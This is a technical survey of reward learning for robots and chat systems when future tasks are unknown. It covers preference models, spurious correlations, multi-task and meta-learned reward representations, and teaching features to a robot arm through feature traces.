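# Task-Agnostic Representations of Human Preferences: Reward Learning When Future Tasks Are Unknown

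## The problem: learning what matters before knowing the task

Reward learning is a field of robotics and machine learning that studies how to infer what a person wants from what they do or say. Engineers who write down the goal of an everyday task by hand rarely manage to list every consideration that matters. A reward learning system instead uses demonstrations, physical corrections or choices between behaviours to fit a function that scores behaviour by how well it suits the person. Fitting this function involves finding which aspects of behaviour matter and how they trade off against each other. Research on task-agnostic representations tries to learn which aspects matter once, in advance, so that the result can be used for many later preferences, including ones nobody anticipated.

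*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu et al., 2023) gives the example of a home robot that brings its owner a mug of coffee. When it carries the owner's favourite mug, it should stay close to the table, because a slip from low down is less likely to break the mug. On another day, steam from a hot meal interferes with the robot's sensing, and it should keep well above the table to avoid a collision. A full mug should stay away from the laptop, but one with only a shot of espresso can go right next to it, which leaves the rest of the table clear. The owner's preferences change from day to day, sometimes for reasons the robot has no record of, such as which mug is the favourite, but they still depend on height above the table and distance from the laptop. A robot that already computes these quantities only has to learn how much each one matters that day, while a robot that starts from raw sensor readings has to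 learn everything again.

### Terms and notation

A trajectory, written ξ, is a sequence of states (and sometimes actions) that records one piece of behaviour. For the simulated robot arm that Bobu and colleagues used, a trajectory has 21 states of 97 numbers each, or 2,037 numbers in total. These numbers cover the positions and rotations of the joints and objects. A reward function gives each trajectory a number, and a higher number means the trajectory better fits what the person wants. A feature is one aspect of behaviour that can matter to a person, such as distance from a laptop.

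A representation φ, which many papers call an embedding, is a function that turns the raw trajectory ξ into a short list of numbers (six in the same experiment). A reward head R is the small model that turns this list into a reward for one person or task, so the full reward is R(φ(ξ)).

The simplest head is a weighted sum, θᵀφ(ξ), with one weight in θ for each number in the list. Other heads are small neural networks. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) divides its reward model in the same way but calls the parts an encoder and a decoder. All users share one encoder, which stays frozen after its own training, and each cluster of users has a separate decoder.

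### Preference queries and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference query shows a person two trajectories and asks which one they prefer. People do not answer with perfect consistency, so most methods treat an answer as a matter of probability. The standard choice is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(φ(A))) / [exp(R(φ(A))) + exp(R(φ(B)))]

Suppose that φ returns two numbers in metres, the average height above the table and the average distance from the laptop. Trajectory A gives (0.1, 0.5), so it runs low over the table and far from the laptop. Trajectory B gives (0.4, 0.2). On the day of the full favourite mug, the owner's weights might be −2 for height and +4 for distance from the laptop. A then scores −0.2 + 2.0 = 1.8 and B scores −0.8 + 0.8 = 0. The model predicts that the owner picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.8), or about 0.86.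 On the day of the steaming meal, the weights might be +5 and +1. A now scores 1.0 and B scores 2.2, and the probability of A drops to about 0.23. The trajectories and the representation are the same on both days, so the change in the prediction comes only from the weights.

A program learns from a set of answers by adjusting the reward to maximize the probability that the model gives those answers. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that a comparison conveys at most one bit of information. The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every trajectory would not change any prediction, so preference queries cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

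### What goes wrong when one task teaches everything

When φ and the head are trained together on preference labels from one task, with raw trajectories as input, the labels constrain only the final score. Any φ that lets the head order the training pairs correctly fits equally well, whether or not it contains the aspect the person had in mind. If another aspect varies along with the intended one in the training data, the reward may depend on that other aspect instead. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the labels but is not what the person cares about.

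Hwang and colleagues describe a person who wants a robot to pick up a box big enough for toys. Every query shows a large red box and a small blue one, so a reward that scores only redness makes no errors. In their simulated version with cubes, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward for the picking task got 98% of new comparisons right when the colours stayed as they were in training, and 54%, close to chance, after the researchers swapped them. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so the reward favoured the wrong cube most of the time. The drop varied a lot between tasks. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 99% for pushing without images, but from 100% to 5% for pulling with images. The researchers deliberately made colour and size correlate perfectly, so these results show how bad the failure can get but give little evidence of how often it happens.

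Misleading correlations can also arise without anyone planting them. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward function for a simulated robot that feeds a patient. Most of the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. On that side of the face, the distance between spoon and mouth shrinks together with the signed difference in their positions, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The learned reward relied on the signed difference, so it gave a higher score to a spoon behind the patient's head than to one that fed the patient. This happened because the training set, despite its 52,326 comparisons, contained too few trajectories in which one quantity fell without the other.

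Physical corrections have the same weakness. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) observe in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that a person who drags a robot arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's distance from the table edge, path length and posture. When they placed a harmless cup beside the laptop, none of the models they compared could learn from robot corrections that the laptop was the object to avoid. One of the models learned this when the researchers kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead.

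Chat systems also learn rewards from comparisons, and they have this problem with text. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) names response length and style as typical causes. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) show more generally that if two underlying factors correlate perfectly in the data, no method can use preferences alone to separate their effects. For example, if work-related questions always receive formal answers, it is impossible to tell from the labels whether people like the formality.

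A single task can also leave a feature untaught. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, imagine someone who demonstrates how to carry a coffee cup and concentrates on keeping it upright, so that the cup passes the laptop at all sorts of distances. Perhaps the distance does not matter to this person, or perhaps it does and they had no attention to spare. In their model the probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

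exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

where θᵢ is the true weight of feature i and βᵢ is how carefully the person attended to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the data. When βᵢ is close to zero, every value of θᵢ fits equally well, and indifference looks exactly like inattention. In Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, the proposed repair is a preference query whose two trajectories differ in just the doubtful feature. That works if the feature is already on the system's list, which both papers assume.

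The gap is more serious when the list of features must itself be learned. A feature that doesn't affect the current labels can disappear from φ, even though a later task may depend on it. In simulations, Bobu and colleagues found that a network with random weights was often a better starting point for learning new rewards than one they had first trained on preference queries.

### Two conditions

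Their answer was to ask people which behaviours are alike, learn the representation from those judgments, and learn rewards afterwards. They set two conditions for such a method, which define "task-agnostic" in practice. First, the designer assumes no task distribution, so nobody has to specify beforehand which tasks or reward functions will occur or how likely each one is. Second, training does not use a population of reward functions, meaning a set of rewards from different people or tasks, each with its own training data.

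These are easy to confuse because the usual approach tends to break both. Multi-task pretraining fits one shared representation to several reward functions, and someone has to choose functions that cover the future tasks. In their survey *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) make a similar complaint about meta-learning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one: "we now trade hand-crafting features for hand-crafting task distributions".

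But a method can meet either condition without meeting the other. For example, an engineer might write a list of features for a kitchen robot. This uses no reward data, so there is no population of reward functions, but the list still encodes a guess about the tasks. If the engineer never pictured a household with a sleeping baby, the list will leave out noise. The same goes for an engineer who trains a network on a substitute exercise, such as reconstructing camera images, chosen with certain uses in mind.

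Suppose a company trains a shared representation on the stored preferences of 500 past customers. This requires a large population of reward functions, but nobody has to specify what customer 501 will want. The representation may still serve that customer badly if they resemble none of the 500, because the data can contain assumptions that no designer stated. The people who supply the data can also introduce such assumptions. Bobu and colleagues concede that people who judge similarity draw on the tasks they already have in mind.

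### Four requirements and a formula

The 2024 survey covers more than 100 papers on how robots represent tasks. It sets out four requirements for a representation:

- It captures every relevant aspect of the task, so that a reward on top of it can express what the person really wants.
- It leaves out irrelevant aspects, and with them the openings for spurious correlations.
- Learning it takes little human time and effort.
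- People can interpret it and use it to understand what the system does.

Bobu and colleagues then combine these in one measure of how well a robot's representation φ_R aligns with a person's representation φ_H:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = − min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R)

Here s is a sequence of states, and o_R and o_H are what the robot and the person observe of it. F is a matrix, so Fᵀφ_R is a linear transformation of the robot's list of numbers. The sum measures how much the person's list differs from the best such transformation. The last term subtracts a penalty for every number in the robot's list, and the designer sets the size of the penalty through λ. Higher values of ψ are better.

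In the mug example, φ_H might return the height h and the laptop distance l. If a robot representation returns h + l and h − l, a linear map can recover both features, because half the sum is h and half the difference is l. The recovery error is zero and the penalty is 2λ. Adding the colour of the mug leaves the error at zero and raises the penalty to 3λ. Returning only h + l lowers the penalty to λ, but then no linear map can recover h and l.

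The restriction to linear maps accounts for human effort, since simpler maps take fewer labels to fit. Explainability has no term of its own, but the survey argues that it follows almost automatically, because if people's own features are easy to recover, the robot can show them examples labelled in those features.

The formula is a useful definition, but nobody can compute it for a real person because φ_H is inside that person's head. The survey also offers no practical way to solve the optimisation. Counting dimensions is only a rough measure of relevance, since a representation with few dimensions can still include a useless one. When a person has many tasks, φ_H has to reflect the tasks that matter to them, so the target still depends on a task distribution even if no designer specifies one.

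*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) adds a kind of error that the four requirements do not single out. Besides missing a relevant feature or including an irrelevant one, a system can represent a feature at the wrong level of abstraction. Someone who says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" probably wants the coffee kept away from phones as well. If the system learns a feature that covers only laptops, the error will not show until there is a phone on the table.

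The survey's main conclusion is that better structure gives better alignment and always takes more human effort. Systems that work directly on raw observations need more task data. Feature lists and graphs need people to build and extend them. Methods that learn from proxy tasks need a designer who can think of good ones. This is a reasonable reading of the literature, but the survey discusses only three studies that quantified alignment, and each compared only some of the options.

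### Two measures

Researchers comparing representations mostly fall back on two quantities they can compute. One is feature prediction error, a practical version of the recovery term in the formula. Bobu and colleagues (2023) froze the representation, fit a linear regression from its output to the true features on 80% of a set of trajectories, and took the mean squared error on the other 20%, where lower is better. The measure requires known true features, which limits it to simulations and to studies where the experimenters told participants what to consider. It also doesn't penalize irrelevant content in the representation.

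Test preference accuracy is the share of unseen preference queries for which a learned reward correctly predicts the person's answer. Guessing gives 0.5. Bobu and colleagues chose 20 reward functions at random, trained a reward head for each on top of every representation using 10 to 190 queries, and averaged the accuracy on held-out queries. The measure requires only people's answers, so it also works outside simulation. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) recasts the four requirements as completeness, simplicity, minimality and explainability, and uses test preference accuracy to measure completeness.

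High accuracy can be misleading. Tien and colleagues let simulated robots optimise rewards that had scored well on unseen comparisons, and set the results beside those of robots that optimised the true reward:

| Task | Test preference accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding a patient | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
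| Scratching an itch | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The unseen comparisons came from the same kinds of trajectory as the training data, but a robot that searches for the highest reward soon produces other kinds. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun at high speed. The training data had barely covered this behavior, and the learned reward scored it far above reaching the target.

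## The usual route: training on many reward functions

A network trained on labels for one reward function can fit them without representing anything they don't depend on. The usual remedy is to train on many reward functions together, so that the representation also includes aspects of behaviour that matter to only some of them. This usually violates both conditions for a task-agnostic method, but a new task may then need only a few dozen answers from a person, and one recent method needs none.

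### Shared layers and separate heads

Multi-task pretraining starts with m training preferences, which can come from different people or different tasks. Preference i has its own set of labelled comparisons, Dᵢ. The lower layers of the network compute φ(ξ) for every trajectory, and on top of them sit m separate heads, R₁ to R_m. For each comparison, the program passes both trajectories through the shared layers, scores them with the head for that preference, and adjusts the weights to make the recorded answer more probable under the Bradley-Terry model. An answer from person 7 therefore changes head 7 and the shared layers but no other head. Over the whole data set, training minimises

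− Σᵢ Σ₍A,B₎∈Dᵢ log P(A preferred to B; φ, Rᵢ)

where A is the trajectory that won the comparison. At test time the designer discards the m heads, freezes φ and fits a new head to the new person's answers.

The mug example shows why this can work. Suppose one training customer scores trajectories by −2h + 4l and another by 5h + l, where h is height and l is laptop distance. A representation that returns only these two scores is enough for both customers and for a third who weighs height and distance equally, because h + l is 2/11 of the first score plus 3/11 of the second. Any other weighting of h and l is also a combination of the two scores. With only the first customer in the training data, φ could have returned −2h + 4l alone, and no head could then have produced h + l. Even with both customers, no combination of the scores measures how much noise the robot makes, so the representation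 still doesn't work for the household with the sleeping baby.

Adding more reward functions also doesn't help when the trajectories are badly chosen. In the box example of Hwang and colleagues, size and colour always go together. A second person who wants small boxes would give the opposite answers to the first, but a network that detects only colour would still fit both people.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, applied the design to chat responses. They replaced the last layer of Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google, with a set of learned features (32 in the main version) and gave each rater a vector of weights on them. Once the features are frozen, fitting a new user's weights is an ordinary logistic regression that has no false minima and needs little data.

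The researchers simulated their raters. They wrote programs to measure 13 properties of a response, such as its length or its share of adverbs, and each rater either liked or disliked each property. The model was not given the 13 measurements and had to learn its own features from the raters' choices. The researchers trained it on 60 raters and tested it on 500 new ones. Its accuracy on test preferences was 54.8% with one label from the new rater, 70.5% with ten, 76.6% with 30 and 79.0% with 90.

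One of their comparisons is probably the best argument for using a population. They trained the same language model on the same kind of data without identifying which rater gave each label, then fitted a separate last layer for each new user. With ten labels per user, this did only about as well as a model that assigns everyone the same reward. The features that predict the average opinion were apparently not the ones raters disagreed on.

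The simulation favors the method because every new user cares about the same 13 properties as the training raters. Barreto and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which the raters were eight or ten existing reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences. They held out one rater at a time, and their method matched or beat the non-adaptive model in most cases.

### Learning a starting point

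Meta-learning does not set aside a fixed φ. It looks for initial weights for the whole reward network from which a few training steps on a new task lead to a good reward. Gleave and Habryka (2018) and Xu and colleagues (2019) had already tried multi-task and meta-learning for inferring rewards from demonstrations. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, brought the idea to preference queries, using an algorithm called Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML). Its update is

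ψ ← ψ − β ∇_ψ Σᵢ L(ψ − α ∇_ψ L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

Here ψ stands for all the weights of the reward network, L is the Bradley-Terry loss and Dᵢ holds the comparisons for training task i. ψ − α ∇_ψ L(ψ, Dᵢ) is a trial adaptation, one gradient step of size α on task i. The outer L measures the network's loss after that step, and the outer gradient step, of size β, changes the starting weights to lower that loss across the training tasks. The starting weights may be mediocre for every training task, as long as they work well after a short adaptation. For a new task, the program takes up to 40 adaptation steps on the person's answers. Whenever more answers arrive, it starts again from ψ and adapts to all the answers collected so far.

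The paper's problem statement assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution, p(T), as the training tasks. In one experiment, for example, a simulated cheetah had to learn to run at 1.5 metres per second, and the ten training tasks were the other speeds from 0.25 to 2.75 in steps of 0.25. The learned reward was good after about 100 queries, while PEBBLE, an earlier method that starts without data from other tasks, did not come close to matching it with 1,000.

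The main experiments used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening doors and closing windows. Hejna and Sadigh pretrained on ten tasks and tested on six others, computing the labels from each task's true reward. The robot succeeded nearly every time on almost all the test tasks, using 200 to 2,500 comparisons for each. PEBBLE needed 20 times as many comparisons to do as well.

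This reduced the number of queries enough for a real person to answer them. A user who knew the benchmarks taught the simulated arm to close a window with 64 queries in about 45 minutes, including the robot's training time. PEBBLE failed at this task with the same amount of feedback, but it made real progress on closing a door with 100 queries. Hejna and Sadigh think this is because an arm can close the door just by slamming into it, while their pretrained reward, learned from tasks where handles mattered, encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. They list the door among the cases where pretraining can constrain the new reward too much.

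### Fewer labels, or none

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) needs no labels on the new task. Human annotators compare 100 pairs of trajectories for each of two or three source tasks. An encoder turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers. It has a separate input layer for each task, so robots with different joints can share the rest of the network. For every labelled pair, a second network compresses the difference between the two lists. A training penalty pushes these compressed differences toward the same average and spread in every source task. This discourages the network from encoding which task a pair came from, while another part of the loss makes it keep the information about which trajectory the annotator preferred.

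The robot's attempts at the new task provide unlabelled pairs. The program matches them to the labelled source pairs by optimal transport, a method for pairing up two sets of points with the least total mismatch. Here the mismatch depends on how well the distances within one set correspond to the distances within the other. Each new pair then receives the predominant label among the source pairs it matches, and pairs that look unlike anything in the source data count for less. The robot starts with the reward model from the source tasks and keeps updating it with these labels.

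On simulated manipulation and walking tasks, this method did as well as learning from comparisons labelled with the new task's true reward, and sometimes better. When the source labels came from a different robot, performance dropped by 5 to 15 percentage points. A physical arm stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and put an object in a container in 6 of 10. With an older method that matches raw trajectories, it stacked cubes in 2 of 10 attempts and put the object in the container in 1 of 10.

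The preferences that carried over seem to be for generally competent movement. In the compressed representation, the direction from rejected to preferred behaviour corresponded most strongly to progress towards the object, less strongly to a direct path, and only weakly to smooth motion. Almost everyone wants these things from a robot arm. The experiments measured success at the task (or, for walking, the standard reward), so we can't tell from them whether one household's wish to keep mugs away from the laptop would transfer. Nobody labels the new task, so a person whose wishes for it differ from the annotators' has no way to express them.

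PREC, a method from *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, trains one half of its model, a shared encoder, without a population of reward functions. The encoder learns by predicting how the robot's state will change in the next time step, which requires recorded behaviour but no preference labels. The decoders still depend on labels from many users. In the experiments, 30 scripted users each marked 50 or 100 short trajectories as good or bad, depending on the simulated robot. PREC assigns each user to the decoder that best explains their labels, retrains each decoder mainly on its own users' labels, and repeats. Other users' labels get 5% weight, which keeps a decoder with few users from overfitting.

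With three or five decoders, average satisfaction was higher than with a separate model for each user or one model for everybody. Removing the pretrained encoder lowered average satisfaction from 0.766 to 0.643 for a one-legged hopping robot, but only from 0.798 to 0.784 for the cheetah. All 30 users weighed the same three features, and the researchers tested the policies on the same users whose labels had trained them. How well PREC would work for new users, or for real people, is still unknown.

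### Outside the training population

A new head cannot recover a feature that φ has dropped. Wang and colleagues describe it as an open challenge to transfer to preferences that depend on behavioural dimensions absent from every source task. Hejna and Sadigh expect that training a reward from scratch would be better than adapting theirs for a task far outside the training distribution.

A milder mismatch between training raters and new users does less harm. Barreto and colleagues varied how often the training raters liked each property while keeping the new users' tastes fixed. Accuracy fell, but by much less than for the model that treats everyone alike. The 13 properties stayed the same, so φ could still contain every feature needed to represent the new users' tastes.

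Adaptation can fail even when models have all the correct features from the start, as they did in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026). The models were transformers, the kind of network behind chat systems. They took a person's past comparisons as input and predicted the next answer without changing any of the network's weights. They were trained on simulated people from two clusters of reward weights, and the harder test used people from a third cluster. GPT-2, an early language model retrained for this purpose, predicted preferences with 92.5% accuracy for new people from the training clusters and 69.4% for people from the third. A much simpler single-layer transformer fell from 93.6% to 78.3%.

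For the single-layer transformer, the mathematics explains what goes wrong. Write d for the difference in features between the two options, θ for the person's weights, and z for the answer, which is +1 or −1. The model reduces a person's answers to the average of z·d, which with many answers approaches

μ(θ) = E[tanh(½ dᵀθ) d]

It then has to recover θ by multiplying μ(θ) by one fixed matrix, learned from the training population. But tanh flattens out for large inputs, so no single matrix works for everyone. Suppose each query varies only one feature, by one unit. A weight of 1 then gives tanh(0.5) = 0.46, and a weight of 4 gives tanh(2) = 0.96. A matrix that correctly turns 0.46 into 1 turns 0.96 into about 2.1 instead of 4. For somebody who cares four times as much about the laptop as about height, the model would predict answers as if the ratio were about two to one.

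Sun and colleagues fix this with response times, because people tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of decision-making, the difference in reward between two options equals half the average answer divided by the average response time. Adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on the third cluster to 87.5%. The gap was smaller in real data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods. Given 16 earlier choices, the model without response times got 67.5% right for people like those in training and 63.1% for a held-out group. With response times, it got 71.0% and 70.5%.

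The paper concludes that this kind of model, however expressive, cannot adapt to unseen people from binary choices alone. That claim goes further than the proof, which covers only the single-layer transformer with its fixed matrix. When the features are known and vary enough, ordinary logistic regression can recover θ from choices alone, because how often a person picks one option over another shows how strong the preference is. This is a good reason to fit a new head to each new person, as Barreto and colleagues do, instead of relying on an adaptation rule learned from other people.

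### Splitting the labels

All these methods also have to divide their labels. With a fixed budget of k labels and m reward functions, each gets k/m. Adding reward functions makes it more likely that some of them depend on the feature a future user will care about, but it leaves less evidence about each one. Published experiments differ enormously in how many labels they use:

| Method | Training rewards | Labels for each | Total training labels | Labels for a new task or person |
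|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hejna and Sadigh, Meta-World | 250 | 6,000 | 1,500,000 | 200 to 2,500 |
| Barreto and colleagues | 60 simulated raters | about 3,200 | 192,000 | 1 to 90 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 or 3 tasks | 100 | 200 to 300 | 0 |
| PREC | 30 scripted users | 50 or 100 | 1,500 or 3,000 | not tested |

The 250 reward functions in Meta-World are 25 variations of each of the ten training tasks, such as different positions for the door. A program computed the labels from the known rewards, so people didn't have to supply them. If they did, pretraining would reduce the total labeling work only after many tasks. For opening a drawer, pretraining cut the number of comparisons from 20,000 to 1,000. At 19,000 saved per task, the robot would have to learn about 79 tasks of this kind to make up for the 1.5 million pretraining labels.

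The approach looks much weaker when it has only as many labels as people could realistically provide. Wang and colleagues ran Hejna and Sadigh's method with 100 labels for each source task and 100 human labels on the new task, and it performed poorly throughout. They blame the shortage of source data. They say the original pretraining set had roughly ten thousand labels, but Hejna and Sadigh's appendix describes 1.5 million. Wang and colleagues also used only two or three source tasks, so the comparison does not separate the effect of too few labels from that of too few tasks.

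PREC gives more direct evidence that thinly spread labels are a problem. One of its baselines fitted a separate network to each user's 50 labels and then grouped users whose networks gave similar scores. With five groups, the silhouette score (a measure of how well separated the groups are, with a maximum of 1) was 0.12, compared with 0.54 when PREC pooled labels within groups during training. Pooling makes up for the shortage of labels, but everyone in a group then receives the same reward.

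Barreto and colleagues reach a conclusion that seems to point the other way, namely that a fixed budget is best spent on as many raters as possible with one label each. They derive a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. With m raters and n labels from each, and leaving out a smaller term, the bound is

√(2g(W/n + B)/m)

W is how much the model's error varies within one rater's answers, B is how much its average error varies between raters, and g depends only on the confidence we want in the bound. More labels per rater shrink the W term but leave the B term unchanged, so even infinitely many labels from the same 60 people would leave some uncertainty about everybody else. For a fixed total k = mn, the expression becomes √(2g(W + nB)/k), which is smallest at n = 1.

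This doesn't remove the label-splitting problem. The bound describes how well training error predicts population error, and one label from a rater gives almost no information for fitting 32 personal weights. To extend the bound to new users, Barreto and colleagues treat the fitting of those weights as part of the model, which requires a further batch of labels from every training rater. If that batch has 30 labels, as in most of their tests, each rater must supply at least 31 labels instead of one. They found that accuracy rose as they went from 20 raters to 100, but they lengthened training in proportion, so each rater supplied about as many labels as before. The 100-rater version therefore used about five times as many labels in total, so the experiment can't show how best to divide a fixed number of labels among raters.

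## Teaching one feature at a time

Multi-task pretraining collects judgments about whole behaviours and trains a network to find the features behind them. People can often name the feature themselves. Someone who pulls a robot arm away from a laptop usually knows that the laptop was the reason. The robot could therefore learn the feature "closeness to the laptop" directly from that person, before anyone decides how much it should matter. This approach divides the labels among features instead of reward functions, and every later reward can use all the features.

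### Feature traces

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduced the feature trace, a way to teach a robot a single feature. The person starts with the robot arm in a state where the feature is strongly present and guides it to a state where the feature is absent. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, they put the gripper right above the laptop and lead it away until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this several times, in different directions and from different heights, because the method works best when the traces cover the space well.

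A trace is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ in which φ(sᵢ) ≥ φ(sⱼ) whenever i < j. The feature φ assigns one number to each state, and a trajectory's value is the sum of φ(s) over its states. The representation consists of several taught features, with one number for each.

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) chose traces over the more obvious approach of showing people single states and asking for the feature's value. A network would need a very large number of such values, and people give them unreliably. To give a trace, a person only has to know in which direction the feature falls.

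Each trace also contains many comparisons. Any earlier state should have a higher value than any later one, so a trace of 31 states, the average length in the 2022 experiments, gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, and ten such traces give 4,650. Because one movement of the arm produces all 465 pairs, they carry much less information than answers to 465 separate questions, but they take the person much less effort.

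The program trains a neural network φ on these pairs by minimising

L_ord = − Σ log [ exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))) ]

where s is the earlier state in each pair and s′ the later one. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a single feature in place of the reward.

Order within each trace is not enough. The network could let φ fall from 9 to 7 along one trace and from 3 to 1 along another, although both start right above the laptop and both end at a comfortable distance. The program therefore assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low value. It pairs every start with every other start and every end with every other end, which gives N(N − 1) equivalence pairs for N traces, or 90 for ten traces. Their loss is

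L_equiv = − Σ log [ exp(φ(s) + φ(s′)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))² ]

An equivalence pair contributes least to the loss when its two values are equal. The fraction is then 1/4 and the contribution is log 4, or about 1.39. Values of 2 and 0 would contribute 2.25. The total loss is L_ord + λL_equiv. Because ordered pairs far outnumber equivalence pairs, Bobu and colleagues set λ to 10 and added each equivalence pair to the data five times. Finally, the program rescales the network's output so that the weights on different features are comparable.

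For some features, a person cannot always start a trace at the feature's maximum. One feature in the experiments penalised positions above either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, positions between them. A useful trace may start between the objects, where the feature is only partly present. The person can then specify that the trace starts at, for example, 60% of the feature's range. The program adds the missing 40% to the network's value for that state before comparing it with other starts.

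Traces determine the order of the states and the two ends of the scale, but they provide little information about the spacing in between. Suppose the comfortable distance from the laptop is 30 centimetres. A feature with values of 1, 0.5 and 0 at distances of 0, 15 and 30 centimetres fits the order as well as one with values of 1, 0.9 and 0 at the same distances. A robot that has to trade laptop distance against height could choose a different path with each version, and the person's traces don't determine which version is right.

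### Noticing that a feature is missing

Nobody has to foresee which features to teach. In the online version of the method, the robot starts with a few known features and moves along the trajectory that suits its current reward best. When a person pushes the arm, the program works out how the push changes the trajectory and what that does to the known features. It then calculates the smallest push that would have changed those features in the same way, and computes a confidence value

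β ∝ 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a*‖²)

where a is the actual push and a* the smallest one. If the two are almost the same size, the known features explain the push and β is high. If most of the push had no effect on the known features, β is low. Below a threshold of 0.1, the robot stops and asks the person for traces of a new feature.

The new feature starts with a weight of zero. The program then goes back to the original push and updates the weights:

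θ_new = θ − α(Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ))

Here τ is the planned trajectory, τ_H is the trajectory after the push, Φ adds up each feature along a trajectory, and α sets the size of the step. The weights act as penalties, so a push that lowers the total closeness to the laptop raises the penalty on closeness. The program updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, which after teaching is the new feature.

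This procedure meets both conditions for a task-agnostic method because it needs no population of reward functions and the list of features can grow after the designer has finished. However, the robot first has to do something a person objects to, and the person has to be there to correct it. A clumsy push also lowers β, so the robot may ask for a new feature when it already has the right one. The network can only learn features that it can calculate from its inputs. In these experiments the inputs were positions and orientations at one moment, so the robot could not have learned about speed or noise from any set of traces.

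The offline version starts with an empty list of features. The person teaches each feature in turn, then gives a few demonstrations. The program learns the weights from those demonstrations.

### Tests with experts and novices

Bobu and colleagues tested six features on a real robot arm with seven joints. One was the feature about two objects. The others were height above the table, the angle of a coffee cup, closeness to a laptop, closeness to a laptop moved to places it had not occupied during training, and closeness to a person, which extended three times as far in front of the person as at their sides. Someone who knew the algorithm recorded 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the moved laptop and the two objects. The researchers then compared the learned values with the true ones in 10,000 random states within the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace.

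Four traces were enough to teach table height and closeness to a laptop well. Other features needed more. For the feature involving two objects, the network learned only the general shape when its input was all 27 position coordinates of the joints and objects, because of spurious correlations among those inputs. It learned the fine detail when the researchers gave it only the nine coordinates of the gripper and the two objects.

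Teaching a feature directly reduces the problem of spurious correlations but doesn't eliminate it. Each state was fully described by 97 numbers, and networks trained on so few traces often picked up accidental patterns in those numbers. The researchers cut the inputs to 36 numbers and, in the main tests, used either the positions or the orientation of the gripper, depending on the feature. When they used all 36 together, the learned features for the moved laptop and for closeness to a person became significantly worse. An automatic rule for choosing between positions and orientation was right about 85% of the time. Whoever selects the inputs is assuming something about which features people will want to teach, even though the training involves no task.

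Twelve people who did not know the algorithm then taught table height, closeness to a laptop and closeness to a person, with ten traces for each. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse, which several found frustrating. Their features had errors much closer to those of expert-taught features than of an untrained network. The difference from the experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but 12 people are too few to conclude that novices teach as well as experts. All twelve participants had a technical background. The experimenters told them which features to teach, so the study does not show whether people can teach a feature they notice only when the robot does something wrong.

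The researchers also tested whether taught features lead to better rewards. They compared their method with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to produce a reward directly from demonstrations. In the first set of tests, the robot knew two features, one of them irrelevant to the task, and lacked a third. Traces for the missing feature, plus a correction, gave a more accurate reward than demonstrations at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations averaged 61 states and the traces 31.

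In the second set of tests, the robot had no features at the start, and the true reward weighted one, two or three features equally. The trace method used one demonstration and up to 10 traces for each feature in the task, while the baseline used up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. Both methods produced equally good behaviour with one feature, but the trace method did better with two or three.

Features taught by novices gave more mixed results. Rewards built on them were still more accurate than those learned from expert demonstrations when only one feature was missing, but had no reliable advantage when novices had taught all the features. The comparison favoured the demonstrations, which came from an expert moving the real arm, while the feature traces came from novices using a mouse. Still, small errors in several features can add up in a weighted sum, which matters because the method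 is meant to build up a list of features over time. Bobu and colleagues suggest checking each new feature before the robot uses it, for example by showing the person the behaviour it leads to.

Also, each true reward in these tests depended only on features that the robot already knew or that someone had taught it, so the results show how well the method works when no relevant feature is missing.

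### When context changes what a feature is worth

A taught feature gives closeness to a stove the same value whether the stove is hot or cold. Adding temperature as another feature in a weighted sum does not fix this. If the reward is θ₁ × distance + θ₂ × heat, an extra step away from the stove is worth θ₁ at every temperature.

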